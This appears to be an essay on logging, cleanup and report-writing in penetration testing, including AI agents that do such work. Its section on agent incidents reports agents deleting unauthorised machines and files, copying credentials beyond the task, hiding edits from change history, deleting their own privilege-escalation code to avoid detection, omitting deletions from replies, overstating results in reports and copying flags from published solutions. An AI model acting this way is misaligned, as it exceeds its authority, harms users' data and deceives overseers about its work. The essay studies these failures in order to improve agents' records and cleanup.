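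That source can be a comparison of the machine before and after the test. Suppose one of the client's administrators lists FILE-02's accounts, scheduled tasks and system files, and whether remote desktop is on, before testing begins and again after cleanup. The test may have left behind anything that appears only on the second list. Anything that appears only on the first has disappeared, which would reveal a tester who deleted something belonging to the client. If the lists include file hashes, they also show which files have changed.

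Here the comparison shows one new file, in a temporary folder on FILE-02. The server recorded its creation time as 10:38, but the server's clock runs four minutes fast, so the file dates from 10:34, when Okafor ran the inventory tool. Okafor's access to the network had ended by the time the file was found, so it goes on the change list as unreversed and remains on FILE-02 until the client deletes it.

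The comparison doesn't detect the problem with the setting, because remote desktop is off on both lists. If the administrator had also recorded the stored policy value, the first list would have supplied the missing original. The comparison also misses `inv.exe`, which arrived after the first list and was gone before the second. The total of six therefore comes from combining the log with the comparison. If a tool created a file and then deleted it, the file would be missing from both, so Okafor's log completeness is at most 5/6.

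On a busy server, employees and routine updates also make changes between the two lists. The administrator can reduce this noise by leaving out shared folders and making the first list just before the test, but someone still has to explain each remaining difference. The ratios also count every change equally, although a forgotten administrator account is much more dangerous than a small temporary file.

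### Agents that deleted the wrong things

Most documented cases of AI agents wrongly deleting things come from programming and other computer work. They show how an agent's cleanup can go wrong, but not how often an offensive agent would clean up properly after a penetration test.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. The model couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, stopped their active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine may have been lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

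OpenAI attributes such behaviour in programming work partly to the model assuming that an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. PTES's rule on logs takes the opposite approach and prohibits changes unless the client has authorised them. An agent with this tendency could treat a list of prohibited deletions as permission to delete everything else, so its rules of engagement should instead list what it may delete.

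OpenAI rates misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking for approval or disabling monitoring systems. OpenAI simulated its internal use by having GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, continue from the same points in earlier sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often, though the absolute rate remained low.

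In a separate test, OpenAI placed other people's changes in a model's workspace and measured whether it could do its task without overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and equal to it on a measure that also required finishing the task. OpenAI had given earlier models cautionary instructions but trained the caution into GPT-5.6 instead, so the result is some evidence that an agent can be careful with other people's data without a reminder in its instructions. The test didn't measure whether the agent removes its own artifacts.

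Soon after GPT-5.6 was released, users reported that it had deleted their files. According to Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), this most commonly happened when the model had full access and ran without a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits damage. He said the model tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining the variable that points to the user's home directory, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI knew of "a handful" of cases. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) also mentions the deletion of entire operational databases, but this is weaker evidence because it comes from an AI-generated assessment of a press article.

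An agent that cleans up after a penetration test could easily make a similar mistake, because removing temporary files is the first step on PTES's list. Checking each path against the change list before deleting it would prevent many such errors. The harness could enforce this by blocking the deletion of anything the agent hadn't created during the test.

Concealment is rarer in these sources, but it is closer to what PTES's rule on logs is meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* says that early versions of the model broke rules and then tried to hide it. In one case, according to Huang, the model edited files it had no permission to change and kept the edits out of the project's change history. Huang reports that such episodes occurred in fewer than 0.001 percent of interactions in internal testing. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card, describes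 code that gave the model unauthorised privileges and deleted itself after running. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity described this as "cleanup to avoid detection".

The code in that run removed itself, as PTES requires, but nobody had authorised it and the model hadn't disclosed it. A test that scores an agent only on what remains on the machine would reward this behaviour. According to the same notes, the final version of the model did not behave this way, but Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

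An agent can also mislead the user by not mentioning a deletion. In *CRITICAL*, a post on the support forum of the programming tool Cursor, a user reports that an agent deleted a script when asked a theoretical question. In its visible reasoning, the agent acknowledged the mistake and considered advising the user to restore a backup, but its reply didn't mention the loss. Nobody appears to have verified this account. If it is accurate, the agent's stored reasoning was a better record of the deletion than its reply.

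The broadest collection of incidents is *Documented AI Agent Incidents* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) counts erasing evidence as a form of deception. But no agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its transcripts or other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them.

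This is a reason to store an offensive agent's execution trace where the agent can't change it. The early Mythos version could keep its edits out of a change history in its workspace, but the evidence survived elsewhere. The collection can't be used to estimate how often agents succeed in erasing evidence, because a successful case would be less likely to be noticed. METR also notes that it relies mostly on public reporting and that companies may have missed or withheld more serious incidents.

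Agents can also leave behind copies of credentials. In another case from OpenAI, a job on a remote machine couldn't read its cloud files. The user had asked only that the work keep running, but GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden stores of credentials, copied a file of access tokens and two other files to that machine, and restarted the job. Each copied file should go on a change list and be removed. If someone else could have read the tokens in the meantime, the client should also revoke them.

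An agent's session files can also contain credentials, because they store its commands and their outputs. If an agent had done Okafor's work, reading the settings file on WEB-01 would have put the passwords for `websvc` and `backup` into its session files. The command that created the test account would have added a third password, which Okafor masked in the handwritten log. These files are also the best record of the test, so the harness can keep a masked copy long term and destroy the original when the contract requires it. Masking changes a file's hash, so the harness should record the hashes of both versions and note what it masked. Otherwise, someone checking the files later could mistake the masking for tampering.

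## Writing a findings report that others can check

When cleanup ends, R. Okafor has an action log, a change list with two open items, and an encrypted folder of screenshots and tool output. Most people at the client will read only the report, so anyone who doubts a statement in it needs a way to find the record that supports it.

### What goes into the report

OWASP's outline starts with a version table, the testers' names and qualifications, and the agreed scope. It then lists the limitations, such as areas that were out of bounds, broken functions, and a lack of time, credentials or cooperation. A client needs these to interpret a lack of findings. If Okafor never had time to test the wholesaler's payment page, finding nothing there is no evidence that the page is safe. The outline's timeline gives only the duration of the engagement, so nobody could use it to match a server failure to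 a tester's command.

The executive summary gives managers the purpose of the test, the main findings as business risks, and ways to prevent similar problems. The technical part lists each finding in a table with its reference number, title and risk level. Testers then describe each finding's likelihood and impact, how to exploit it and how to fix it. They mask any passwords, personal information and card details.

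The appendices explain the method and the risk scale, and can include a checklist of every test, even those that found nothing. OWASP tells testers to tidy up tool output before including it. Tidying saves the reader time but hides what the tester cut, so the tester should also keep the original output.

PTES divides the report into an executive summary and a technical report. The summary contains an overall risk score, statistics and a prioritised plan of repairs. If the objectives changed during the test, it lists every change and links to the letter of amendment. The technical report follows the course of the attack, from what the testers learned about the company to what their access would mean for its business. It includes a timeline of the exploitation and covers machines the testers failed to exploit, so Okafor's refused login at 10:19 would belong there. It also records which of the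 client's defences detected or stopped the testers. The masking rule in PTES's *Post Exploitation* chapter applies to passwords and other sensitive details, which would include employees' personal data.

The NIST guide has less on layout, but it notes that managers, security staff and system owners may each need a different format. Reports for internal use should contain the method, the results, the analysis, and a plan of action and milestones, which turns each weakness into specific, measurable tasks. The guide also covers work that testers do before writing. Scanners report many weaknesses that don't exist, and a second scanner may repeat the first one's mistake, so examining the system by hand is slower but usually more accurate. Testers should also look for root causes, because installing one missing patch doesn't repair a company's patching process. They should tell the client's contact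 about some findings immediately instead of waiting for the report, such as when they gain administrator rights on a critical system.

OWASP's layout suits an engineer who has to fix one weakness, because everything about it is in one place. But Okafor used an upload form to reach a settings file, then used a password from that file to reach another server, and separate findings can obscure that sequence. PTES's layout preserves it, but the engineer has to collect the details of one weakness from several chapters. Writing a separate report for each audience gives each reader less to read, but the reports can end up contradicting each other. If Okafor lowers a risk rating in the engineers' version and forgets to change the managers' version, the two groups will rely on different ratings.

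None of the three outlines has a heading for cleanup, so testers have to add one themselves.

### One finding, written twice

Suppose Okafor's first draft contains this finding:

> **Poor password management (Critical).** Credentials exposed on the web server allow an attacker to fully compromise the internal network. Improve password management.

An engineer can't tell from this which password to change or where to find it. The main claim also goes far beyond the log, in which Okafor used the password on only one file server.

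The second draft follows OWASP's fields and adds two. Zeltser's *Security Assessment Report Template* includes a field explaining how the reader can confirm the weakness. An optional field marks a finding as "confirmed", or as "potential" if it comes from unverified automated output.

| Field | Finding F-02 |
|---|---|
| Title | Password in a settings file on WEB-01 gives access to FILE-02 |
| Risk | High. An intruder must first reach WEB-01, which finding F-01 (the upload form) makes possible. |
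| Confirmation | Confirmed on FILE-02. Not tested on other servers. |
| Description | The file contains passwords for `websvc` and `backup`. FILE-02 refused `websvc` but accepted `backup`, which can create accounts there. |
| Log entries | 10:19, refused login. 10:23, successful login. 10:52, account created. |
| Evidence | E-03, settings file with masked passwords. E-04, terminal output of both logins. E-05, terminal output of the account's creation. |
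| How to confirm | Look for the creation of `pt_okafor` in FILE-02's log. It appears at 10:56, because the server's clock runs four minutes fast. |
| Remedy | Change both passwords, remove them from the file and reduce the rights of `backup`. Check that FILE-02 refuses the old password. |

The log entries alone wouldn't support the whole finding. NIST's seven fields don't include the account under which a command ran, so the 10:52 entry shows that Okafor created an account, but E-05 has to show that `backup` had the right to create it. An engineer who opens E-05 and sees a different account name can reject that part of the finding and still accept the rest.

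The report also needs a cleanup statement:

> Okafor made six known changes to WEB-01 and FILE-02 and reversed four. Remote desktop on FILE-02 is off, but its original policy value is unknown. A temporary file that `inv.exe` wrote at 10:34 is still on FILE-02 and contains account names. The client should delete the file and look for the original policy value in a backup.

The shorter statement "All artifacts removed" would be false because the temporary file is still there. Okafor could have written it in good faith before the client's comparison revealed that file, and the client would have had no reason to look for a leftover list of its accounts. The statement would also leave out the problem with the remote desktop setting, which Okafor needed to restore rather than remove. The word "known" is needed because both the log and the comparison may have missed some changes.

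### From stored output to an agent's report

An agent can write its report from whatever part of the session is still in its input, or a separate model can write it from stored results. *ICSSPulse* (Takaronis, Kollarou and colleagues, 2026) describes the second approach in enough detail to trace the information from start to finish. Its platform tests industrial control systems, such as the controllers of a water treatment plant. A person chooses the operations through a web page, and GPT-4o-mini writes the report.

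During the test, the platform stores the category, parameters and output of each operation with a timestamp. This record is like an action log without comments, so it doesn't include the purpose of each operation. Users can also choose which results to keep for the report, but they can't add back any they leave out.

When the user requests a report, the platform selects a limited number of stored items. Takaronis and colleagues don't specify the limit or how the platform selects the items. In a long test, the platform could leave out the one operation that changed a valve.

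A program then reduces the selected items to a few facts about each target. It takes machines, open ports and services from scans. For operations over Modbus, an industrial protocol, it takes device numbers, registers (numbered memory locations) and whether each operation succeeded. In one of their own tests, the authors wrote 500 to the register for a fill valve in a simulated water tank, but the register ended up at 5 because of how the simulator scales values. If the summary kept only the register and the success, a model could easily report that the tester had set the valve to 500.

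The published algorithm has no equivalent step for OPC UA, the other protocol the platform supports, although the paper's description mentions results from both. The researchers used OPC UA to change the speed of a simulated motor. If the software follows the algorithm as written, the data the model receives might not include that change.

Next, the platform looks up protective measures in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques and defences, for the services and actions it has observed. It can therefore recommend a measure just because a service exists, even if nobody has demonstrated a weakness in it. The platform puts these recommendations in one section, which avoids repetition but separates them from the findings they belong to. For the managers' version, the model receives only overall statistics and the recommendations, so most of the reasoning about business consequences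 has to come from the model itself.

The model then writes the text. Takaronis and colleagues say that the platform prevents unsupported findings by restricting the model to the supplied data. Their evaluation showed that the platform could produce both kinds of report, but they didn't measure whether the statements were accurate. The algorithm also has no change list, so even a report that is faithful to the data might leave out that the valve needs resetting.

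Requiring evidence for each finding prevents some of these errors. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) describes a harness that attacks a practice Windows network and attaches tool output to its findings. For 89 percent of findings, this evidence included the full command, its raw output and an interpretation. The evidence was incomplete for 8 percent, and for 3 percent it was only a pointer to a file or other stored data. The harness downgraded six findings to "unconfirmed" because the model had described them without running any tool. This check is good at catching invented work but less useful when real output doesn't prove the claim beside it, such as when an agent recovers a flag without demonstrating the exploit it describes.

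### When the target returns misleading evidence

Genuine tool output can also mislead, because some defenders plant decoys and false responses to confuse intruders. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects an agent's conclusions. They placed a proxy between the agent and Juice Shop, OWASP's deliberately vulnerable practice web shop. The shop processed every request normally, but in half the runs the proxy altered selected responses before the agent saw them. This removed some of the evidence for a weakness that was still there.

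The experiment used three weaknesses:

- **SQL injection**, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form. Whenever a recognised attack worked, the proxy returned a failed login or an empty search result.
- **Access to another customer's basket.** The proxy made the first two successful attempts look as if the agent had received its own empty basket. The third response was genuine.
- **A password hash inside a login token.** The proxy removed the hash from the first token, but later logins returned it.

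Chen and colleagues ran each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max, 15 times on each weakness with genuine responses and 15 times with altered ones, for 450 runs in total. A run counted as successful if the agent obtained the evidence and reported the weakness as verified, and its execution trace supported the claim. Two AI judges assessed each report without being told the model or the condition, and agreed on 416 of the 450. A human expert then audited all 450.

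| Weakness | Successful runs, genuine responses | Successful runs, altered responses |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 33 of 75 (44.0%) | 0 of 75 |
| Another customer's basket | 34 of 75 (45.3%) | 30 of 75 (40.0%) |
| Password hash in token | 63 of 75 (84.0%) | 44 of 75 (58.7%) |

The agents worked harder on the altered SQL injection task but made no progress. The median run had 14 more actions and 9 more repeated actions than its counterpart with genuine responses. In 19 runs the agent tried a different approach, but none of these produced proof. An agent could get past the proxy by writing the attack with escaped characters, which the shop decoded but the proxy didn't recognise. The proxy also made many more alterations here than in the other two tasks, where it stopped after one or two. That may explain the collapse better than anything specific to SQL injection.

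An agent that honestly reported no proof also failed, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the agents wrote 75 false reports. Chen and colleagues ran 18 more pairs with one model and twice the time. With altered responses, 14 reports didn't claim a verified SQL injection, 4 were ambiguous and none clearly claimed one. Failures in this smaller set were typically missed weaknesses, which can give a client false confidence, rather than invented findings.

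In one of the main runs, Qwen3.7-Max made 85 requests without obtaining proof, then reported a search with a percent sign as a verified SQL injection. A percent sign is an ordinary wildcard in database searches. The agent's instructions were to treat the target's responses as untrusted and to call a finding verified only if it had concrete, reproducible evidence. An engineer who repeated the search would probably have spotted the mistake if the report included the exact request.

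Agents seemed to do better at the writing stage in the token task. They recovered the hash in 45 of the runs with altered responses, and 44 of those runs ended in a supported report.

### Measuring support and disclosure

Two ratios capture different ways in which a report can fail:

- Support = claims that the record backs ÷ checkable claims in the report.
- Disclosure = significant recorded actions that the report mentions ÷ significant recorded actions.

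Suppose an action in Okafor's engagement is significant if it changed one of the client's systems or was an attempt to log in to one. All eight entries in the log excerpt qualify. Running the inventory tool counts as a change because it left a file behind.

A short report might contain three claims: the upload form accepted a program, a settings file contained a password, and that password opened FILE-02. The log and evidence support all three, but the report discloses only two of the eight actions, the upload and the successful login. A longer report might describe all eight actions accurately and add four claims: that Okafor removed every artifact, restored the original remote desktop setting, went unnoticed by the staff, and could have reached every other server.

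| Report | Support | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 3/3 = 100% | 2/8 = 25% |
| Long | 8/12 = 67% | 8/8 = 100% |

The scores diverge because support is scored from what the author wrote and disclosure from what happened. An invented sentence lowers only support, and an omitted account lowers only disclosure. An agent could get full marks for support by writing one safe sentence, or for disclosure by pasting in its whole log. The scorer should decide which actions are significant before reading the report, since it is easy to dismiss an omission as unimportant afterwards.

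Both ratios also depend on the quality of the record. The claim that the inventory tool only read information was mistaken, but it would count as supported if checked against Okafor's own log.

Existing ways of scoring security agents' reports measure something slightly different. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) uses a language model to match a penetration-testing agent's findings against a list of weaknesses known to exist in the target. If an entry in the list is too general, an agent can get credit for a different weakness of the same type, and if it is too specific, the model may reject a correct finding that the agent reached by another route. An agent could do well on this score without mentioning an account it left behind. *SecRespond* (2026) scores reports on investigating a break-in, with up to three points per issue for discovering it, giving evidence and attributing it, and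 two more on some issues for the repair plan. Its judge is not allowed to give credit for something the agent "probably checked but didn't report", which applies the principle of disclosure to break-in investigations.

The best figures on how agents' reports compare with their actions come from programming. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37 percent) and two or more in 100. The 37 percent is a share of reports, so the share of claims that were false or unsupported could be much lower.

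Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims from cases in which a user had challenged an agent and the agent had admitted the error. In 69 percent of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Often the agent had done real work and run real checks, but the checks didn't establish what it claimed. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the previous version. A penetration-testing agent could make the same mistake by confirming that one uploaded page was gone and reporting that the server was clean. *MCAIR* (2026), which studies agents that falsely report completing a task, treats such a report as a mismatch with the run, not as proof that the agent meant to deceive. Under its definition, an agent that uses a different method from the one requested can still be faithful if it clearly discloses the change.

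Software can find many of these errors. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra their classification of common errors, along with each report and the record of the work that preceded it. The model found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of its flags were correct. It found only 60 percent when they simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. Both the classification and the reports used to test the model came from one collection of programming sessions, so it might do worse on penetration tests.

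*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined disclosure in 5,115 sessions from the same collection. The agents' final messages referred to about 9 percent of their recorded actions on average. Some omission is reasonable, because the median session had 59 actions, many of them routine, and nobody needs to hear about every file an agent opened. However, the true share may be even lower than 9 percent, because the study relied partly on a language model to match claims to actions, and hand checks showed that the model accepted too many matches.

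The paper's other main result is more relevant to cleanup. When an agent followed its plan, its report matched what it had done. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than its actions. The comparison used broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, so it doesn't show that any particular report was false. But if penetration-testing agents share the tendency, one that planned to delete a test account and then ran out of steps might still report the account as deleted. A reader could catch that error by looking for the deletion command in the execution trace.

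## What standards, writeups and recorded runs would teach a model

A model can learn about penetration testing from standards, client reports, write-ups of practice targets and recorded runs. A standard requires testers to list their changes but doesn't show anyone making the list. A client report contains the finished list. A write-up explains how its author reached a flag, and a recorded run contains every command with its output.

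The table compares these materials on what an agent would need to see to copy good record-keeping. It describes what each normally contains, though individual documents vary.

| Material | Logging during the work | Cleanup | Admitting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | The rule, and sometimes the fields to fill in | The steps, without anyone carrying them out | The duty to list changes that testers could not reverse |
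| Client reports | At most a finished log in an appendix | The outcome, if the author included it | Limits of the test and open items, in the author's selection |
| Practice-target write-ups | None, because the author writes afterwards | No reason to include it | Some dead ends, usually on the way to success |
| Recorded runs | The harness's trace, plus the agent's own log if it kept one | Only if the agent did it | Every failed command, but often only from runs that succeeded |

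Client reports could be the best source of testers' admissions about what they failed to do. A client who receives everything PTES asks for gets a record of the testers' actions, the machines they failed to exploit, and the changes they couldn't reverse. But these documents explain how to break into a particular company, so clients have good reason to keep them private.

Final reports also leave out much of the work that went into them. R. Okafor's lists the temporary file left on FILE-02, but not the mistaken log entry or the before-and-after comparison that exposed it. A model trained on thousands of such reports might learn to write a convincing cleanup statement without learning to check the machine.

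### PTES and its summaries

In the post-exploitation chapter of PTES, the stated purpose of this phase is to find out what a compromised machine is worth and to keep control of it for later use. The rules on logs and change lists come near the beginning. Four instructions for lasting access come much later, including one that a backdoor must survive a restart when possible. The chapter ends with four cleanup steps, after a section on moving to other machines. These steps and their introduction take up fewer than a hundred of the chapter's several thousand words.

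A tester who reads the whole PTES chapter learns that whoever installs a backdoor also has to remove it. A model may not be trained on the two instructions together, because developers often rewrite documents before training. *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026), for example, turns security texts into questions with answers of one or two sentences. If someone did this to the chapter, a correct answer to a question about keeping access could easily leave out removing the backdoor.

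The chapter is also unfinished. Under the heading on recording keystrokes, a contributor doubts whether it is legal to capture an employee's private messages and asks, "anyone know?" The next lines give a tentative answer that depends on the company's policy. The headings "Previous Audit reports" and "Security Policies" have no text under them, and a warning about chat programs, copied from the section above, still refers to a web browser. A human reader will recognise a draft and look up the law, but plain next-word training doesn't distinguish a contributor's guess from an agreed rule. However, one short passage is unlikely to have much effect on a large model.

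Summaries of the standard can introduce further errors. The Art of Service's *PTES-POST-4*, a page on a compliance website, describes the cleanup requirement as removing all artifacts and giving the client "a written attestation of cleanup". The page is labelled "Verified against the published standard", but the post-exploitation chapter mentions no such attestation, either in the cleanup steps or in the rules for protecting the client. The closest requirements there are to hand over the change list and to prove that the testers destroyed the client's data.

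A client may reasonably want a signed statement, and a contract can require one. The more serious problem is that the summary leaves out changes testers could not reverse, which, under PTES, testers should mark clearly. Okafor could not truthfully attest that everything was gone. A model that learned the duty from the summary would have a reason to claim complete removal, while the original would teach it that testers should report an incomplete cleanup. The Art of Service also lets AI agents query its database directly, so an agent could pick up the error during a test even if the page was never in its training data.

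### What books and courses leave out

Human testers learn much of their work from books and courses. In *Secure Penetration Testing Operations*, a paper for the 2016 Black Hat security conference, McGrew examined how well these materials teach testers to protect their clients and themselves. He reviewed 16 books chosen by their popularity in Amazon searches, four standards or guidance documents, and the public material of three courses.

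For each of the 23 works, McGrew answered eight yes-or-no questions. Seven were about precautions, such as encrypting the client's data or communicating with the client securely. The eighth asked whether the work taught an insecure practice without explaining the danger. McGrew read the sections that looked relevant in the table of contents, then skimmed the remaining pages for a few seconds each. One paragraph was enough for a yes, even in a book of more than 500 pages.

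Even by this lenient measure, 14 of the 23 works covered none of the seven precautions, and only four covered more than two. Twenty taught at least one insecure practice without a warning. Some books had readers keep access to a client's machine by leaving a remote shell open with no password, or by turning on an old, unencrypted Windows service. PTES prohibits such a shell because it requires authentication on any means of access that testers leave in place. It also covered five of McGrew's seven precautions, the most of any standards document.

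Four works explained how to keep the client's systems secure, on the principle that a test shouldn't leave them less secure than before. This was the criterion closest to cleanup, but some of the four may not have covered cleanup itself, because a work could meet it with advice about passwords on backdoors and never mention removing the backdoors. Eight works covered the safe storage or deletion of client data. None of the questions concerned action logs, so the study can't show whether the books taught logging.

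One person did all the coding, quickly, and McGrew named only the one book that covered all seven precautions, so nobody can recheck the other results. The materials are also at least ten years old. But McGrew's argument that testers work the way their learning materials showed them applies even more directly to a model that learns by reproducing text. Models do train on such books. *Primus* (2025), a set of training data for security models, includes about 2.9 million tokens (words or parts of words) from cybersecurity books.

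### What developers put into security models

Developers of security models use texts from standards bodies. Ovadia and colleagues list OWASP and NIST material among their sources. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026), which describes a small Spanish-language model, lists 151 documents from OWASP's Web Security Testing Guide and 952 from the Spanish edition of HackTricks, a popular reference on attack techniques.

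*RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed counts for an open model with 8 billion parameters. The table lists the sources most relevant to penetration testing.

| Source | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| NIST publications | 1,015 | 30.2 million |
| Hacking articles | 1,384 | 19.3 million |
| Capture-the-flag write-ups | 596 | 11.0 million |
| Null Byte hacking tutorials | 1,002 | 4.4 million |
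| OWASP | 125 | 0.5 million |

Most of the collection is filtered web text, and OWASP and NIST together make up about a quarter of one percent. The collection has about 20 tokens from capture-the-flag write-ups for every token from OWASP. NIST contributes more than either, but its guide to security testing is at most one of the 1,015 NIST publications included. The list of sources doesn't include PTES or client reports, although the web text may contain copies of either.

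The next stage of training also favors the attack material over the NIST guide. Suryanto and colleagues used language models to turn selected sources into 266,000 practice conversations. The sources included the OWASP documents and the write-ups but not the NIST publications. One model planned the conversations from instructions that listed the phases of a penetration test as reconnaissance, enumeration, exploitation, post-exploitation, mitigation "and so forth". The suggested topics included building commands, explaining how intruders keep access, and handling errors. Cleanup and record-keeping were not among the suggested topics or requested elsewhere in the instructions, but the planner could add topics, so some conversations may cover them.

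In *MiST*, a language model does rewrite the standards. It paraphrases each source document and turns it into a blog post or textbook chapter, in addition to producing the short questions and answers. Ovadia and colleagues then have the same model score the results for factual accuracy and other qualities, and discard anything with an overall score below 8 out of 10. This should remove obvious nonsense, but it may be less good at catching a plausible extra duty, like the attestation on the compliance page, because the model that invented it is also checking it.

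The method improves models' knowledge of security. Average accuracy on 13 tests rose by 13.1 percentage points for the smaller *MiST* model and by 8.6 for the larger. But the tests use tasks such as answering multiple-choice questions, classifying vulnerable code and identifying the group behind an attack. They don't show whether a model that can answer questions about change lists would keep one during a penetration test.

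Models have shown a similar gap between knowing attack techniques and carrying them out. In an experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-4o, now an old model, correctly answered 88 percent of multiple-choice questions about capture-the-flag techniques but solved only 19.5 percent of the challenges. Giving it access to reference material during the task raised the share solved to 36.5 percent. The gap may be smaller for a simple duty like writing down a command. However, an agent finds out when it has failed a challenge, but gets no such signal when it forgets to keep its log.

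### Write-ups and simulated runs

Write-ups have become a major source of training data for offensive agents. He et al. report that one project collected 6,188 of them, covering 4,610 problems from 543 competitions between 2017 and 2025. Another system, Pentest-R1, started from 500 expert walkthroughs. These texts often include the author's reasoning and dead ends, so they are more informative than a list of commands.

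The failures in a write-up usually come before an eventual success, though, because people mostly publish solutions to problems they solved. He and colleagues note that successful attack paths are overrepresented in the collection. A model can therefore learn to report that one approach failed and another worked, but it will have far fewer examples of authors who stop, explain that they found nothing, and list what they tried. Clients need that kind of report when a test finds no way in.

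The project with 6,188 write-ups trained on simulated runs rather than directly on the write-ups. One language model played the competitor and proposed commands, while another played the computer and made up plausible replies. The simulated runs have the same format as recorded ones but don't require the original target, which may no longer exist.

A simulated computer is poorly suited to teaching an agent about side effects. When Okafor ran the inventory tool, a real server wrote a file that nobody expected. A model that imitates a terminal would have to invent that file, remember it, and include it when the competitor later listed the folder. Otherwise, the agent in training would always find that its cleanup had worked.

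### What agents' recorded runs contain

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 240 challenges from four benchmarks. Each attempt could cost up to $3 in model use. A planning agent delegated tasks to other agents, and the researchers' software, CTF-ABACUS, merged all the agents' steps (tool calls with their outputs) into one chronological list.

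An AI judge then labelled each step with a PTES phase and a more specific technique, and identified the first step that actually exploited the target. The software located the first appearance of the flag. A run counted as a genuine solution if the exploit came before the flag and the flag came from the target. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.6 Sol, independently profiled each of the 1,435 attempts, producing 2,870 profiles. Security researchers re-judged 92 cases without seeing the AI judges' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5 percent of the verdicts of a genuine solution and 86.7 percent of the verdicts that a flag had appeared without a demonstrated exploit.

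The steps were distributed as follows, according to the Claude judge.

| PTES phase | Share of all steps | Most common technique, with its share of the phase |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 52% | Probing a live service (27%) |
| Vulnerability analysis | 19% | Varies with the type of challenge (at most 18%) |
| Exploitation | 15% | Writing a script to solve the challenge (40%) |
| Post-exploitation | Under 2% | Reading the captured flag (80%) |

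Because PTES treats cleanup as part of post-exploitation, cleanup steps should mostly fall in the last row. In 250 average steps, fewer than five would come after exploitation, and fewer than one of those would do anything but read the flag. Milner and colleagues counted 12 techniques in this phase but named only the most common, so the others could include a few deletions. They report no category for cleanup or keeping a log. Their method discards steps that only pass work between agents, so the count may omit some of the agents' notes to each other.

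Reporting in these runs is also very different from what a client would expect. Of the runs where agents obtained the flag without a demonstrated attack or a verified derivation, 24.8 percent contained a reporting step and 23.4 percent contained a flag submission. Of the runs where the flag came from an executed attack, both figures were 1.8 percent. The similar rates suggest that "reporting" here mostly meant submitting the flag.

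In the study's main result, executed attacks produced 72.9 percent of the agents' 1,056 flags, ranging from 62 to 87 percent across the four benchmarks. The agents worked out another 10.9 percent by reasoning, and human reviewers confirmed the derivations. Of the remaining 16.2 percent, most were exposed somewhere the agent could read them, and only 17 flags came from memory or an outside source.

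Two of those cases would make bad examples for an agent that has to write truthful reports. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to analyse, but it described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the correct flag. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, found the organisers' published solution on GitHub, and copied the flag from it. Both runs count as successes if the only check is whether the flag is correct.

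Developers often use that check to select runs for training. Milner and colleagues point to CTF-Dojo, a project that trained agents on 486 runs verified only by their flags. If those runs resembled the ones in this study, roughly one in six would lack both a demonstrated attack and a verified derivation. Such runs are difficult to filter out with a simple test. When the researchers searched for suspicious keywords in the command that produced the flag, the search matched 28.2 percent of the runs with a real attack and 29.0 percent of the unsupported ones. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one challenge and a shortcut in another, so a developer has to examine the steps that came before it.

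### What an agent would copy from them

An agent trained to imitate these runs would probably learn to investigate a target at length, write a script for the attack and read the flag. Many of its training examples would end at that point. This is inferred from the contents of the runs, because Milner and colleagues did not train a model on them.

The preference for scripts could make an agent's records harder to check, since a script that makes several changes may appear in the trace as one command. An agent that copied this style would have to make its scripts write their own logs.

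Selecting only successful runs also removes most examples of agents honestly reporting failure. Successful runs still contain mistyped commands and refused logins, which can teach an agent how to recover. But the developer would discard a run that ended with "I could not reach the target", even if that was the most accurate report in the collection, and would keep the run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro invented a route to the flag.

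A model might still combine these sources. It might learn from a standard that it must remove any account it creates, learn the command for removing it from a manual and the attack from a recorded run, and then use all three on a client's server. General training also includes a lot of text about cleaning up after technical work. But the recorded runs don't show the complete sequence, in which the agent creates an account, writes it down, deletes it and checks that it is gone.

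Operators reset or delete practice targets after the exercise, so cleanup has no point there, and a sensible human competitor would skip it too. The near-absence of steps after exploitation is therefore weak evidence about how the same six models would behave on a wholesaler's file server that an employee has to log in to the next morning.

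## Training an agent to keep records and clean up

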